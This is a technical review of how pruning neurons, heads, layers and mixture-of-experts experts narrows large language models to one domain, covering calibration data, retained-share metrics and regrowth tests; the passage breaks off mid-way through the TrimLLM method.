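# Pruning and expert removal as ways to narrow a language model to one domain

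## What pruning removes from a language model and how removal is measured

Pruning means deleting parameters from a trained neural network or fixing them at zero. The parameters of a large language model, also called weights, are the billions of numbers that training adjusts until the model predicts text well. Developers train these models on text about almost everything, so one model can write Python, explain a contract and suggest a diagnosis. A hospital that wants only the diagnosis has to store the rest as well. Researchers have tried to cut general models down to a single domain. Most of them wanted smaller models, and they report in detail how well the pruned model still performs in the chosen domain but much less about what it can still do outside it.

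Memory is the most common reason for narrowing a model. DeepSeek-R1, an openly downloadable reasoning model with 671 billion parameters, takes up about 1,500 gigabytes in 16-bit numbers and needs 32 graphics processors to hold it, according to *Domain Specific Pruning of Large Mixture-of-Experts Models with Few-shot Demonstrations* (Dong, Peng and colleagues, 2025). Safety is another reason. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) point out in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* that the knowledge needed to make vaccines overlaps with the knowledge needed to make biological weapons. A developer may want to give most users a model that lacks this knowledge. A narrow model might also be easier to verify, and Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) add in *On the creation of narrow AI* that relying on many narrow "tool AI" systems instead of general agents may reduce the risk of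 losing control of AI. A hospital that is short of memory can accept a pruned model with other abilities left in it as long as it still does medicine, but a developer worried about weapons has to check which abilities remain.

### The parts of a transformer

Most large language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represent each token as a long list of numbers called its hidden state. The hidden states pass through a stack of layers, and the model uses the last layer's output to compute a probability for every possible next token.

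Each layer has two halves. The attention half brings in information from earlier tokens, and it consists of several attention heads that work side by side, each with its own weights. The feed-forward half then processes every token separately. Su, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, write its calculation for a hidden state x as

FFN(x) = (σ(x·W_g) ⊙ (x·W_u)) · W_d

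Here W_g, W_u and W_d are matrices of weights, σ is a simple nonlinear function, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The large bracket produces a list with one entry per neuron. Deleting a neuron means deleting its column from W_g and W_u and its row from W_d.

Both halves add their results to the hidden state rather than replacing it, so a model can still run with a whole layer removed. The hidden state passes to the next layer without the removed layer's contribution.

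In a mixture-of-experts model, many small feed-forward networks, the experts, take the place of the single feed-forward half. A router decides which of them process a given token. Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026), in *EMO*, use a typical design with 128 experts per layer, of which one, the shared expert, processes every token. For the other 127 the procedure runs as follows:

1. The router computes a score for each expert from the token's hidden state.
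2. A softmax function turns the scores into positive numbers p that add up to one.
3. The router picks the experts with the highest p.
4. Each chosen expert processes the token, and the layer adds up their outputs, weighting each by its p. The shared expert's output goes on top.

The output is Σ p_i·E_i(x) + S(x), where E_i is a chosen expert and S is the shared one. Only eight experts are active for any one token in this design, but the next token may need a different eight, so all 128 have to stay in memory. That makes experts an obvious thing to prune. When an expert is removed, the router usually chooses among those that remain, so a token that would have used the removed expert goes to a lower-ranked one instead.

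Structured pruning removes whole neurons, heads, layers or experts, leaving smaller matrices that run faster on ordinary hardware. Unstructured pruning sets individual weights to zero anywhere in the network. The matrices keep their shape, and, as *LILA* (2026) notes, the scattered zeros bring a speed-up only on dedicated hardware. In principle, unstructured pruning has an advantage for narrowing because it can cut some of a neuron's connections and keep others, while structured pruning must keep or remove the whole neuron. But the zeroed weights remain in the matrices, so later training can make them nonzero again unless they are held at zero.

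### Importance scores and calibration data

To decide what to delete, one needs a score for each part. The basic score is the change in loss when the part is deleted. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text: it is high when the model gave a low probability to the token that actually came next. Michaud and colleagues define the importance of a part g as

importance(g) = | average loss with g in place − average loss with g deleted |

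The average is taken over a sample of text called the calibration data. Pruning then deletes the lowest-scoring parts first, until the model reaches the desired size.

Measured directly, this takes a separate test run for every part, which is out of the question for the neurons of a large model. The usual shortcut relies on the gradient, the list of slopes ∂L/∂θ_i that tells how fast the loss L changes as each weight θ_i changes. Deleting a part moves each of its weights from θ_i to zero, a step of −θ_i, so the change in loss is roughly

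importance(g) ≈ | Σ θ_i · ∂L/∂θ_i |, summed over the weights i in g

One backward pass through the network computes every slope, but the estimate can be inaccurate because it treats the loss as a straight line over a step that may be long. *Reservoir of Importance* (2026) lists other scores that researchers have used, including the size of a weight and second-order estimates. Second-order estimates also account for how the slope changes, and they date back to the Optimal Brain Damage method of 1989. Experts can be scored with even less computation by counting how often the router picks each one.

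The choice of calibration data strongly affects which abilities a model keeps after pruning. Standard practice, according to *Think Before You Prune* (2025), is to use generic web or encyclopedia text. Salim, Rinartha and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility and Dynamics of LLM Pruning-Recovery Steps*, compared generic and domain data. They pruned a Llama 3 model that scored 72.3% on grade-school maths problems, using 32 calibration examples either from books or from the maths problems' training set. After they deleted a tenth of the heads and neurons, the book-calibrated model scored 18.7% on maths and the maths-calibrated model 70.8%. On general knowledge and science questions, where the original model scored 54.5%, the two scored 50.5% and 51.1% respectively. Calibrating on maths therefore preserved maths performance, but it did not lower performance on the other questions any more than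 calibrating on books did.

A score that uses no data cannot target a domain such as medicine or law. *LILA*, for example, computes importance from the geometry of the weight matrices alone, which is useful when calibration data are private. A large weight is also not necessarily an important one. Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, deleted weights chosen by size in five models and saw no measurable effect.

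Even a good importance score describes the network before pruning. If two parts do the same job, each can look unimportant while the other is present. When Salim and colleagues recomputed importance after pruning, the new ranking of the surviving parts correlated with the old one at 0.95 to 0.98 when a tenth of the network had been removed, but at 0.69 to 0.77 when half had been removed.

### Keeping a domain and removing a domain

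Suppose a model has four parts, and somebody has scored each of them once on medical text and once on legal text.

| Part | Importance for medicine | Importance for law |
|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 1 |
| B | 7 | 8 |
| C | 1 | 9 |
| D | 1 | 1 |

Keep-guided pruning ranks the parts by their importance for the wanted domain and deletes the lowest-ranked ones. Keeping the best half for medicine keeps A and B, which halves the model's size and should leave it good at medicine. But this ranking ignores how important each part is for law. B is quite important for law too, so some legal ability probably survives.

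Removal-guided pruning identifies the parts of the model used for an unwanted domain. Deleting the part that matters for law but not for medicine removes C, which saves less memory and again leaves B, along with A and D.

Part B is a small example of entanglement, in which several abilities use the same parts. Deleting it would hurt law much more, but it would also hurt medicine, by 7 in the table. Whatever the procedure, how far pruning can narrow a model depends largely on how many parts resemble B rather than A and C.

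Part D matters to neither scored subject, but it may matter to chemistry, which nobody scored. Keep-guided pruning deletes it anyway, so it needs no list of unwanted domains. Removal-guided pruning can target only the domains that somebody named and had text for. But any loss of chemistry under keep-guided pruning is a by-product, and only a chemistry test would reveal it.

### Reading a low score

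A model might score 70% on a law exam before pruning and 30% afterwards. One possible explanation is that the remaining weights no longer hold its knowledge of law. Another is that they still hold it, but something stops the model from using it to answer. A third is that the model's output is broken in every domain, so the exam no longer measures knowledge of law.

Broken output is the easiest of these to recognise, at least in bad cases. Su and colleagues deleted ten of the 15,677 experts in DeepSeek-R1, choosing ones that produce extreme values on which the rest of the network depends. The model's score on graduate-level science questions with four options each fell from 71.5% to 5.05%. A model that had lost only its knowledge of science would still pick an option and be right about a quarter of the time, so a score this low suggests that most replies contained no usable answer. The score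 on competition maths also fell, from 97.6% to 4%, but deleting random experts had almost no effect on either test. Dong and colleagues kept a random quarter of the same model's experts, and its score on medical licensing questions fell from 92.66% to 0%. Replies from such models can look like those in *When Reasoning Meets Compression* (2025), where a heavily pruned model repeated "The conclusion is true" until it ran out of space.

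Some tests hide the damage because they don't require the model to write anything. On a four-option question, the tester counts the option the model rates most probable as its answer, so even a model that can no longer write always gives an answer. Subramanian and colleagues set a handful of critical weights to zero in OLMo-7B, a small open model. Its perplexity (the exponential of the average loss, where lower is better) rose from 9.59 to 42,024, a sign that it could no longer produce ordinary text. Its score on four-option science questions fell from 73.3% to 60.5%, which on its own would suggest only mild damage.

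Salim and colleagues used a simple detector for repetitive text to help sort replies to maths problems into correct, wrong but coherent, and degenerate. Degenerate replies rose from 0.3% of problems in the intact model to 27% after half the heads and neurons were removed. At that point, the model pruned with book text as calibration data gave degenerate replies to 51% of the problems, compared with 10% for the model pruned with maths, so part of the apparent loss of arithmetic was a failure to reply coherently. On a test of following instructions, however, the share of degenerate replies rose in much the same way whichever calibration data they used. Degenerate replies probably account for some of any drop in performance outside the target domain.

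If a model pruned for medicine still does well on medical questions in the same format as the law exam, broken output cannot explain its low law score. This check cannot show whether the model has lost its knowledge of law or still has it but doesn't use it.

### The retained share

Raw scores are awkward to compare, because a model that knows nothing scores 25% on one test and zero on another. The measure used here throughout is the share of above-chance ability that the model retains:

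retained share = (score after − chance) / (score before − chance)

OLMo-7B, above, retained (60.5 − 25) / (73.3 − 25), or 73%, of its above-chance score. For DeepSeek-R1 on the science questions, the figure is (5.05 − 25) / (71.5 − 25), or −43%, and a clearly negative value is a sign of broken output. Where the model has to write out a number, as in the grade-school maths problems, chance is practically zero. The maths-calibrated model of Salim and colleagues scored 19.6% on maths and 29.5% on general questions after losing half its heads and neurons. If chance on the general questions is 25%, the model retained 27% of its above-chance score on maths and about 15% on general questions. Pruning made it narrower, but the main effect was to make it worse at both.

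If the model scored close to chance before pruning, the formula's denominator is small, and a point or two of noise can change the result substantially. The score from guessing is also not always one divided by the number of options. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on a widely used four-option test of hazardous biology. O'Brien and colleagues had trained their own comparison model only until it reached 50% on that test. With chance set at 25%, a pruned model that fell from 50% to 46% would seem to have retained 84% of its ability, though it might only be favouring long answers. To address this, they dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868 questions.

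Some studies report only loss, which has no guessing rate. One can still compare the change in loss inside and outside the wanted domain or, as Roland and colleagues do, convert the loss into the share of training compute that would have produced it.

### Regrowth and the data-filtered model

To find out whether a missing ability is gone or only unused, researchers train the pruned model further, usually on text from the unwanted domain, and see whether the ability returns. But this training can also teach the ability anew, so a model trained on a few million words of law will get better at law whether or not any legal knowledge survived pruning. Deeb and Roger (2024) point out in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* that without a baseline, the number of steps a model takes to recover can't show whether the information was hidden or absent.

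The best baseline is a data-filtered model, which developers train from the start without the unwanted domain's data. It never had the ability, so any gain it makes in the test comes from the retraining text. Suppose a pruned model rises from 30% to 50% on the law exam after retraining. If a data-filtered model rises to 49% after training on the same text, the pruned model had little knowledge of law left to recover. If the data-filtered model is still at 32%, most of the pruned model's gain came from knowledge that remained in its weights.

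Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, showed why equal test scores cannot replace this comparison. They trained one small model on English and Korean text and another on the English text alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only model until the two gave nearly the same outputs on both languages, so the bilingual model appeared to have lost its Korean. When they retrained both models on Korean for 500 steps, the bilingual model relearned the language much faster than the English-only model learned it. A freshly initialised network trained to imitate the same outputs learned Korean at about the English-only model's pace, which suggests that the Korean had survived in the bilingual model's old weights. This experiment was on unlearning, which suppresses an ability through training without deleting parts of the model, but the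 same reasoning applies to any pruned model whose remaining weights once contributed to the unwanted skill.

A data-filtered model has still learned grammar and general reasoning, and perhaps a good deal from neighbouring subjects, so it may do better than chance on the missing domain before any retraining. It can also learn the domain from new data. The 6.9-billion-parameter models that O'Brien and colleagues trained without hazardous biology resisted 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of retraining on such material, far longer than models with safeguards added after training. Roland and colleagues still expect data-filtered models to recover partially with enough data or compute. It is therefore fair to require that a pruned model regain its lost ability no faster than a data-filtered model learns it, but unreasonable to require that the ability never return.

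A fair comparison gives both models the same text and the same number of training steps. The models should preferably also be the same size, since a pruned network may relearn slowly just because it is small. Training settings also matter. Lee and colleagues tried several learning rates and judged each model by its fastest recovery. Regrowth does not always require text from the unwanted domain. When O'Brien and colleagues trained their models on ordinary encyclopedia articles, a safeguard that scrambles a model's internal processing of hazardous biology quickly stopped working, while the data-filtered models gained no knowledge of the subject. Recovery training, which often follows pruning to repair the wanted domain, could in principle revive other abilities in the same way.

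Training a data-filtered model takes about as much compute as training the original, and often no such model is available. Deeb and Roger devised a test for factual knowledge that doesn't need one. They took facts that cannot be inferred from one another, such as the years of unrelated events, and applied unlearning methods to all of them. They then retrained the model on 628 of the facts and tested it on 157 others. Since the retraining could not have taught the tested facts, any that the model recovered must still have been in its weights. Across the unlearning methods they tried, retraining recovered at least 88% of the original accuracy. The test suits separate facts better than skills like legal reasoning, because practice on one legal problem helps with the next.

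## Pruning weights and neurons for medicine, law and other domains

After pruning a model for one domain, few researchers retrain it to see which lost abilities return. The three methods examined here, D-Pruner, MixCal and Cus-Prun, are keep-guided and work on dense models (models without experts). Each is meant to produce a small model that does well in one field and stays useful elsewhere, so surviving general ability counts as a success, and the results show how much of it remains after this kind of pruning.

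### D-Pruner

An early attempt came from Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Pruning as a Domain-specific LLM Extractor*. They argued that calibrating on web text neglects the weights that hold domain knowledge, while calibrating on one task damages the model's general command of language. Their unstructured method, D-Pruner, tries to protect both kinds of weight:

1. It estimates each weight's general importance on C4, a large collection of web text, as G = w² / (2·[H⁻¹]). Here H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, and [H⁻¹] stands for the entry on the diagonal of its inverse that belongs to the weight w. G approximates how much the loss would rise if w became zero and the other weights adjusted to compensate.
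2. It takes about 1,000 training examples from the domain and defines a loss with a penalty: L = L_next + λ·Σ G·(w′ − w)². L_next is the ordinary next-token loss, and the penalty grows when training would move a generally important weight from w to a new value w′.
3. It computes the gradient of this loss without actually training. If g is the gradient of L_next and α the learning rate, one training step would move the weight by −αg. The gradient of the whole loss then comes to about g·(1 + 2λα²·G·F), where F, the average squared gradient, stands in for a second derivative.
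4. It multiplies that gradient by the weight to get s, scores the weight as |s + ½s²|, and sets the lowest-scoring half of each layer to zero.

D-Pruner is close to plain pruning on domain text. In the step 3 formula, general importance only multiplies the domain gradient, so a weight with no gradient on medical text scores zero, however much it matters for everything else. The multiplier is also small. With the settings for medicine (λ = 0.1, α = 0.03), G·F has to exceed 5,000 before it doubles the gradient. When Zhang and colleagues left out the general term, perplexity on a medical textbook rose only from 6.96 to 7.23.

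They tested it on Llama 2, an open model from Meta, against other methods. SparseGPT is also unstructured, and LLM-Pruner removes whole units. The results for the 7-billion-parameter version at 50% sparsity (half the weights at zero) were:

| Test | Original | D-Pruner | SparseGPT | LLM-Pruner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical textbook, perplexity | 5.49 | 6.96 | 6.39 | 88.25 |
| Legal text, perplexity | 2.26 | 2.72 | 2.62 | 32.22 |
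| MedNLI (inference from clinical notes), accuracy | 37.6% | 34.8% | 33.5% | 33.9% |
| PubMedQA (questions on research abstracts), accuracy | 39.2% | 58.8% | 53.8% | 51.4% |
| CaseHOLD (matching a ruling to a citation), F1 score | 28.8 | 26.1 | 28.4 | 13.6 |

Zhang and colleagues describe the pruned model as comparable to the original, but the original could hardly do these tasks. MedNLI has three possible answers, so guessing scores 33.3%. D-Pruner kept about a third of the original's margin over guessing, but that margin was only four points, and the sampling error on each score is more than one point. On PubMedQA every pruned model beat the original, even LLM-Pruner's, whose perplexity of 88 indicates a badly damaged model, so the test was not measuring medical knowledge. A variant of D-Pruner that ranks weights within small blocks of columns scored 30.6 on CaseHOLD, above the original.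 Perplexity is the more trustworthy measure here, and SparseGPT had better perplexity than D-Pruner in both domains. D-Pruner's perplexity on the medical textbook rose abruptly as sparsity increased, from 5.91 at 40% to 15.19 at 60% and 223.63 at 70%.

For recovery training, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the original and pruned models on 15,000 medical examples with LoRA, which trains only small added matrices. The original then scored 64.8% on MedNLI and the D-Pruner model 61.9%, a retained share of 91%. But SparseGPT's model, this time calibrated only on web text, reached 68.9%, and even LLM-Pruner's reached 58.7%. The training evidently taught the models the task, and the choice of which weights to prune mattered much less than it had seemed to. Michaud and colleagues later found that random pruning could match selective pruning when training followed.

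All of these tests are medical or legal. Zhang and colleagues use "generality" to mean the ability to do several kinds of task within the domain, so they never measured what the medical model could still do outside medicine. They did compare the weights kept for medicine with those kept for law and for web text. Each set covers half of a matrix, so identical sets would overlap in 50% of the matrix and random sets in 25%. The measured overlap was as low as 35%, which means that at least 70% of the weights kept for one domain were also kept for the other. Zhang and colleagues take the 35% figure as evidence that the domains use quite different weights. However, a model pruned for medicine keeps most of the weights that the same method would have kept for law, partly because large weights tend to score highly on any text.

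### General ability after pruning for law or medicine

The missing general tests came from Williams, Chrysostomou and colleagues (2025), in *Compressing Language Models for Specialized Domains*. They ran D-Pruner on newer models alongside their own method, MixCal, which changes the calibration data that SparseGPT receives. SparseGPT works through the model layer by layer. If X holds the inputs to a layer and W its weights, it looks for a sparse Ŵ that makes ‖XW − XŴ‖² small, so the text that produced X determines which weights seem important. MixCal replaces X with a blend of inputs from domain text and general text:

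Z = √α·X_domain + √(1−α)·X_general

Williams and colleagues set α to 0.5 and used 512 examples of each kind. Pruning Llama 3.1 8B took half an hour with MixCal and over nine hours with D-Pruner.

Their general benchmark consists of ten tests of common sense and reading, such as choosing the right ending for a story. Given the number of options in each test, guessing should score about 35% on the general benchmark, 18% on the legal one and 26% on the medical one. With these chance levels, the retained shares for Llama 3.1 8B at 50% sparsity are:

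| Method and calibration text | General tests | Wanted domain |
|---|---|---|
| SparseGPT, general text | 84% | none (law 60%, medicine 57%) |
| D-Pruner, law | 68% | 66% |
| D-Pruner, medicine | 73% | 67% |
| MixCal, law | 83% | 83% |
| MixCal, medicine | 87% | 77% |

No model lost more of its general ability than of the domain it was supposed to keep. D-Pruner did shift the balance toward the wanted domain, though. Compared with SparseGPT on general text, it kept 6 to 10 percentage points more of its performance in that domain and 11 to 16 points less on general tests. MixCal improved performance in the wanted domain by about 20 points with almost no loss of general ability. Williams and colleagues were aiming for this result, but it is the opposite of narrowing.

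Half of MixCal's calibration data is general text, which may help protect general ability, but a model pruned without any general text can also keep most of that ability. When Williams and colleagues pruned the smaller Llama 3.2 3B with legal text alone, it kept 89.3% of its raw general score. That is about 75% of its above-chance score, compared with about 85% when SparseGPT used general text. Domain text can also slightly improve results on general text. Averaged over five models, adding medical text to SparseGPT's calibration data lowered perplexity from 16.4 to 15.1 on medical articles and from 14.0 to 13.8 on Wikipedia.

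A model for legal work may also need the skills these general tests measure, such as choosing the ending of a story, so the results show little about what it can still do in other subjects. Giving the medical exam to the model pruned for law would be a better check. Williams and colleagues had both benchmarks but report each pruned model only on its own domain and the general tests. Pruning calibrated on general text left 57% of medical ability. There is no obvious reason why calibrating on legal text would leave much more, but nobody has published the figure for these models.

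### Cus-Prun

Cus-Prun removes neurons, which it defines broadly as single rows or columns of any weight matrix. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Pruning General Large Language Models into Customized Expert Models*, describe the wanted model by three properties: a language, a domain and a task. To build a model that summarises Korean legal documents, Cus-Prun takes these steps:

1. It collects one set of documents for each property and varies the other two. The Korean set covers many domains and tasks, the legal set many languages and tasks, and the summarisation set many languages and domains.
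2. For each document, it measures how far a layer's output moves when a neuron is missing. A neuron is irrelevant to the document if its effect is among the smallest σ percent.
3. It calls a neuron irrelevant to a property only if the neuron is irrelevant to every document in that property's set.
4. It deletes the neurons that are irrelevant to all three properties.

These rules preserve more than the ability to summarize Korean legal texts. They also keep neurons that matter for Korean recipes, because those matter for Korean, and neurons that matter for French contract law, because those matter for law. Zhao and colleagues present this as a strength, since they want the expert model to preserve "most general capabilities".

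In their main experiments they removed 25% of the parameters from four models, with no recovery training. They measured general ability with three English tests: MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects), ARC-Challenge (school science) and GSM8K (grade-school maths problems). The expert models kept 77% to 88% of the original's average general score and 79% to 95% of its score on the wanted tasks, before any allowance for chance. Retained shares for individual tests are more revealing:

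| Model | Medical questions (wanted) | Maths in another language (wanted) | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 67% | 73% | 78% | 82% | 63% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 77% | 66% | 74% | 74% | 63% |
| Llama 2 13B | original at chance | 73% | 88% | 92% | 66% |
| Llama 3 70B | 92% | 62% | 77% | 73% | 64% |

Each "wanted" column covers models pruned for that purpose, while the other three columns average over several expert models, so the comparison is rough. Only the largest model kept clearly more of its medical ability than its general ability. When Llama 3 8B was pruned for medical questions, its performance on them fell by more than the expert models' average drop on MMLU.

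A model that Zhao and colleagues pruned from Mistral Nemo for Chinese medicine seems narrower. Its score on a Chinese medical exam fell only from 50.6% to 48.7%, so if chance is 20%, it retained 94% of its score above chance. It averaged 52.4% on the three general tests. Zhao and colleagues give the original model's average as 59.3%, but the three scores they list for it average 67.2%. Using the higher figure, the pruned model retained about 71% on general tests. However, one of those tests is GSM8K, on which every Cus-Prun model lost about a third of its score. Without separate scores for the three tests, it is unclear whether the model lost off-domain subjects or mostly arithmetic.

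Zhao and colleagues also pruned more heavily by combining Cus-Prun with the removal of whole layers. Removing 45% of Llama 3 8B this way lowered its MMLU score from 63.1% to 48.4%, so the model kept about 61% of its above-chance ability across the test's 57 subjects. It kept 85% of its raw score on the tasks the pruning was meant to preserve.

### When the calibration text matters

Calibration data made a large difference in the experiments by Williams and colleagues, and a larger one when Salim and colleagues pruned heads and neurons for maths. In other experiments it made almost no difference. In *Frequency Matters*, Monaco, Cunegatti and colleagues (2026) used an unstructured method to set 25% of the weights in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to zero. They tried calibration texts from five categories, with two procedures for picking the examples. The original model solved 78.1% of the GSM8K maths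 problems, and the pruned models all solved between 74.4% and 76.9%. Maths text was not the best choice under either procedure.

The amount of damage probably explains the disagreement. At 25% unstructured sparsity, the model can do without the deleted weights, whichever calibration text is used to rank them. At 50%, or when whole neurons and heads are removed, pruning has to delete something useful, and the calibration text influences what is lost. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Structured Pruning for Large Language Models with Multi-Domain Calibration*, found a faint version of the same pattern in Qwen2.5-14B, an open model from Alibaba. Calibrating on a mixture of encyclopedia, web, code and maths text instead of a single source made almost no difference to average accuracy when they removed 25% of the model (53.9% to 54.0% either way), but raised it by 1.5 points when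 they removed half. All six of their tests covered common sense and school science, so the results don't show whether the code and maths text preserved coding or maths ability.

The choice of calibration text affects perplexity much more than test scores. *GRASPrune* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) removed 20% of Llama 2 7B after calibrating on either Wikipedia or newspaper text. Perplexity on newspaper text was 63.8 with Wikipedia calibration and 12.0 with newspaper calibration, while average accuracy on five commonsense tests was 62.1% and 59.4% respectively. A large gap in perplexity between two kinds of text may therefore reflect style and format more than ability, which matters for any claim of narrowing based on loss alone. In mixture-of-experts models, the subject of the calibration text also seems to matter less than one might expect. *English Calibration Erodes Lithuanian in Expert-Pruned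 Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2026) reports that the text's language matters far more than its subject, and *Towards Robust Calibration Dataset for Domain-General Mixture of Experts Pruning* (2026) reports that general web text can rival maths text.

### Which abilities fail first

GRASPrune is a structured method with no domain in view. It attaches an adjustable gate to every feed-forward neuron and every group of attention heads, and trains the gates on 512 passages of Wikipedia while the model's own weights stay fixed. Throughout this training it keeps only as many of the highest-scoring units as a parameter budget allows, and afterwards it rescales the survivors. Wang and colleagues then gave the pruned models four tests of different difficulty. BoolQ asks yes-or-no questions about a passage, and SciQ asks simple science questions, usually with a supporting passage. The scores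 for Llama 3.1 8B, with retained shares in brackets, were:

| Parameters removed | GSM8K | MMLU | BoolQ | SciQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0% | 63.4% | 82.1% | 94.3% |
| 20% | 1.7% (3%) | 29.6% (12%) | 68.9% (59%) | 88.1% (91%) |
| 40% | 0.2% (0%) | 25.4% (1%) | 61.6% (36%) | 74.1% (71%) |
| 50% | 0.0% (0%) | 25.4% (1%) | 62.1% (38%) | 60.4% (51%) |

Pruning the first 20% removed nearly all arithmetic ability and most exam knowledge, while SciQ scores declined gradually. Wang and colleagues say BoolQ scores also declined gradually, but about 62% of its answers are "yes", so a model that always says yes would match the scores at 40% and 50% pruning. BoolQ scores had probably reached their floor by then, and the 36% and 38% in the table are too generous.

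The subject of the questions does not explain this order, since SciQ and parts of MMLU both cover science, yet SciQ kept 91% and MMLU 12%. SciQ and BoolQ normally supply a passage that contains the answer, whereas MMLU requires the model to recall it. MMLU is also usually scored by the letter of the chosen option, and a damaged model may lose the ability to match letters to answers. GSM8K is the most demanding because the model must write out a chain of steps. Suppose a problem takes eight steps and one mistake spoils the answer. A model that gets each step right 97% of the time solves 78% of such problems. If pruning lowers its accuracy to 80% per step, it solves only 17%. On a one-step question, the same damage would lower accuracy only from 97% to 80%.

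A collapse on GSM8K can therefore come from moderate damage across the whole network rather than a specific loss of arithmetic. Such damage is easy to mistake for narrowing. A model pruned for law that reads legal passages well but fails at maths seems to have lost an off-domain ability. But GRASPrune produced the same contrast when calibrated only on Wikipedia, with no aim of removing maths. Showing that pruning has removed a subject requires tests of similar difficulty inside and outside the wanted domain.

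### A narrow model that still has to reason

The medical results of Williams and colleagues suggest that pruning also does more damage to the harder tasks within the wanted domain. After MixCal had removed half the weights of Llama 3.1 8B using medical calibration text, the model retained 92% of its above-chance score on PubMedQA, which supplies the research abstract. It retained 69% on MedQA, where it has to work out a diagnosis or treatment from a description of a patient. With general calibration text, it retained 88% on PubMedQA and 52% on MedQA. Medical calibration text therefore helped more on MedQA, the harder test, but the model still lost more of its score there than on PubMedQA.

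Cus-Prun offers a more direct check, because some of its expert models were meant for maths. Zhao and colleagues included English maths problems in the calibration data, then tested the models on maths in German, Chinese and Thai. These models retained 62% to 73% of the original score. Expert models with various purposes retained an average of 63% to 66% on GSM8K. Targeting maths therefore protected maths performance only slightly, if at all.

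However, the collapse that Wang and colleagues observed is not inevitable. At the same 25% ratio, Cus-Prun lowered Llama 3 8B's GSM8K score from 58.3% to 37.0% in tests by Zhao and colleagues, while three other structured methods lowered it to 2.5% or less. The type of pruning makes an even bigger difference. In experiments by Monaco and colleagues, unstructured pruning of a quarter of the weights hardly affected GSM8K. Structured pruning of a quarter of the same model lowered the score from 78.1% to between 4% and 5%, even with maths problems in the calibration data, while BoolQ fell only from 84.5% to about 73%.

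A hospital that wants a model to work through difficult cases faces a trade-off between reasoning and speed. Unstructured pruning preserves reasoning better, but structured pruning gives a faster model that may only be able to answer easy questions. A medical exam made up of short questions would not reveal this problem. Recovery training might repair the reasoning, but the evidence from D-Pruner concerns classification and summaries, and Zhao and colleagues leave open whether their pruned models respond well to further training.

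## Dropping whole layers to fit a model to one domain

Layers are the largest parts that pruning can remove from a dense model. Removing half of them roughly halves the memory and computing time the model needs, on any hardware. But a typical 7-billion-parameter model has only 32 layers, and every token passes through all of them, whatever the text is about. Dropping layers can remove a model's legal ability and keep its medical ability only if some layers matter a great deal for law and very little for medicine.

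### Why a model survives the loss of a layer

If x_ℓ is the hidden state that enters layer ℓ and f_ℓ(x_ℓ) is what the layer adds to it, a model with L layers ends with the running sum

x_L = x_0 + f_0(x_0) + f_1(x_1) + … + f_{L−1}(x_{L−1})

Deleting a layer removes one term from this sum. It also changes the terms from all later layers, because their input now lacks the deleted layer's output. Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, point out that a missing term would hardly matter if the terms were numerous and independent. Although the terms are not independent, the damage stays small if the deleted layer added little to the sum. Early layers are riskier to delete because more layers come after them. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) reports that layers in the second half of a model depend very little on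 one another, which brings them closer to the independent case.

The usual redundancy score follows from this argument. Men, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ShortGPT*, call it Block Influence:

BI_ℓ = 1 − average of (x_ℓ · x_{ℓ+1}) / (‖x_ℓ‖ ‖x_{ℓ+1}‖)

The fraction is the cosine similarity between a layer's input and output, which equals one when they point in the same direction. The average is taken over the tokens of the calibration data. Layers with the lowest BI are removed first.

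Late layers tend to have low BI partly because the running sum has grown long by the time it reaches them. If a layer adds a vector of length 1 at right angles to an input of length 1, BI is 0.29. If the input has length 10, the same addition gives a BI of only 0.005. The last layer is an exception. When Men and colleagues deleted it from Llama 2 7B, perplexity rose from 7.60 to 13.37.

BI measures how far a layer turns the hidden state, and a small turn can still be one that arithmetic depends on.

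### Early results and recovery training

Men and colleagues removed nine of the 32 layers of Llama 2 7B, choosing them with text from books rather than from a target domain. The model's MMLU score fell only from 45.4% to 44.0%, which kept 93% of its margin over the 25% expected from guessing. Its summarization score, however, fell from 19.4 to 0.7. Replacing the missing layers with small feed-forward networks and training the model further raised that score only to 4.9.

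Gromov and colleagues removed a single block of consecutive layers, choosing the block whose input and output pointed in the most similar directions, and then trained the model on 164 or 328 million tokens of web text to recover performance. Llama 2 models held their MMLU scores until about half the layers were gone, then dropped abruptly to the level of random guessing. The drop came at 35% of layers for Mistral 7B and 20% for the Qwen models. MMLU covers 57 subjects, and a model that holds its score after losing a third of its layers cannot have lost many of them, so the layers that look redundant are mostly ones that no MMLU subject needs much.

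Recovery training brought next-token loss almost back to its original level but had only a modest effect on MMLU. Removing the deepest layers, except the last, gave poor results at first, but after the same training it worked nearly as well as choosing the layers carefully. Gromov and colleagues conclude that the training repaired the mismatch where layers had been removed and taught the model little new. However, removing any layers at all lowered Llama 2 70B's score on GSM8K.

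### TrimLLM

Hu, Rosing and Zhang (2024), in *TrimLLM*, made layer dropping part of training for a domain. They treat the attention half and the feed-forward half of each layer as separate units, so LLaMA-7B, a first-generation Llama model, has 64 units to choose from. The procedure is keep-guided:

1. Before training, it measures how important each unit is to the wanted domain and freezes all but the top quarter.
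2. It trains the remaining units for one pass through the domain's training data.
3. It leaves out each surviving unit in turn and measures the model's accuracy on a small sample of questions from the domain.
4. It permanently deletes the unit whose absence hurts accuracy least. If several tie, it deletes the one with the largest activations, on the theory that these carry less specialised information.
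5. It returns to step 2 until the model is small enough or its accuracy falls too far.

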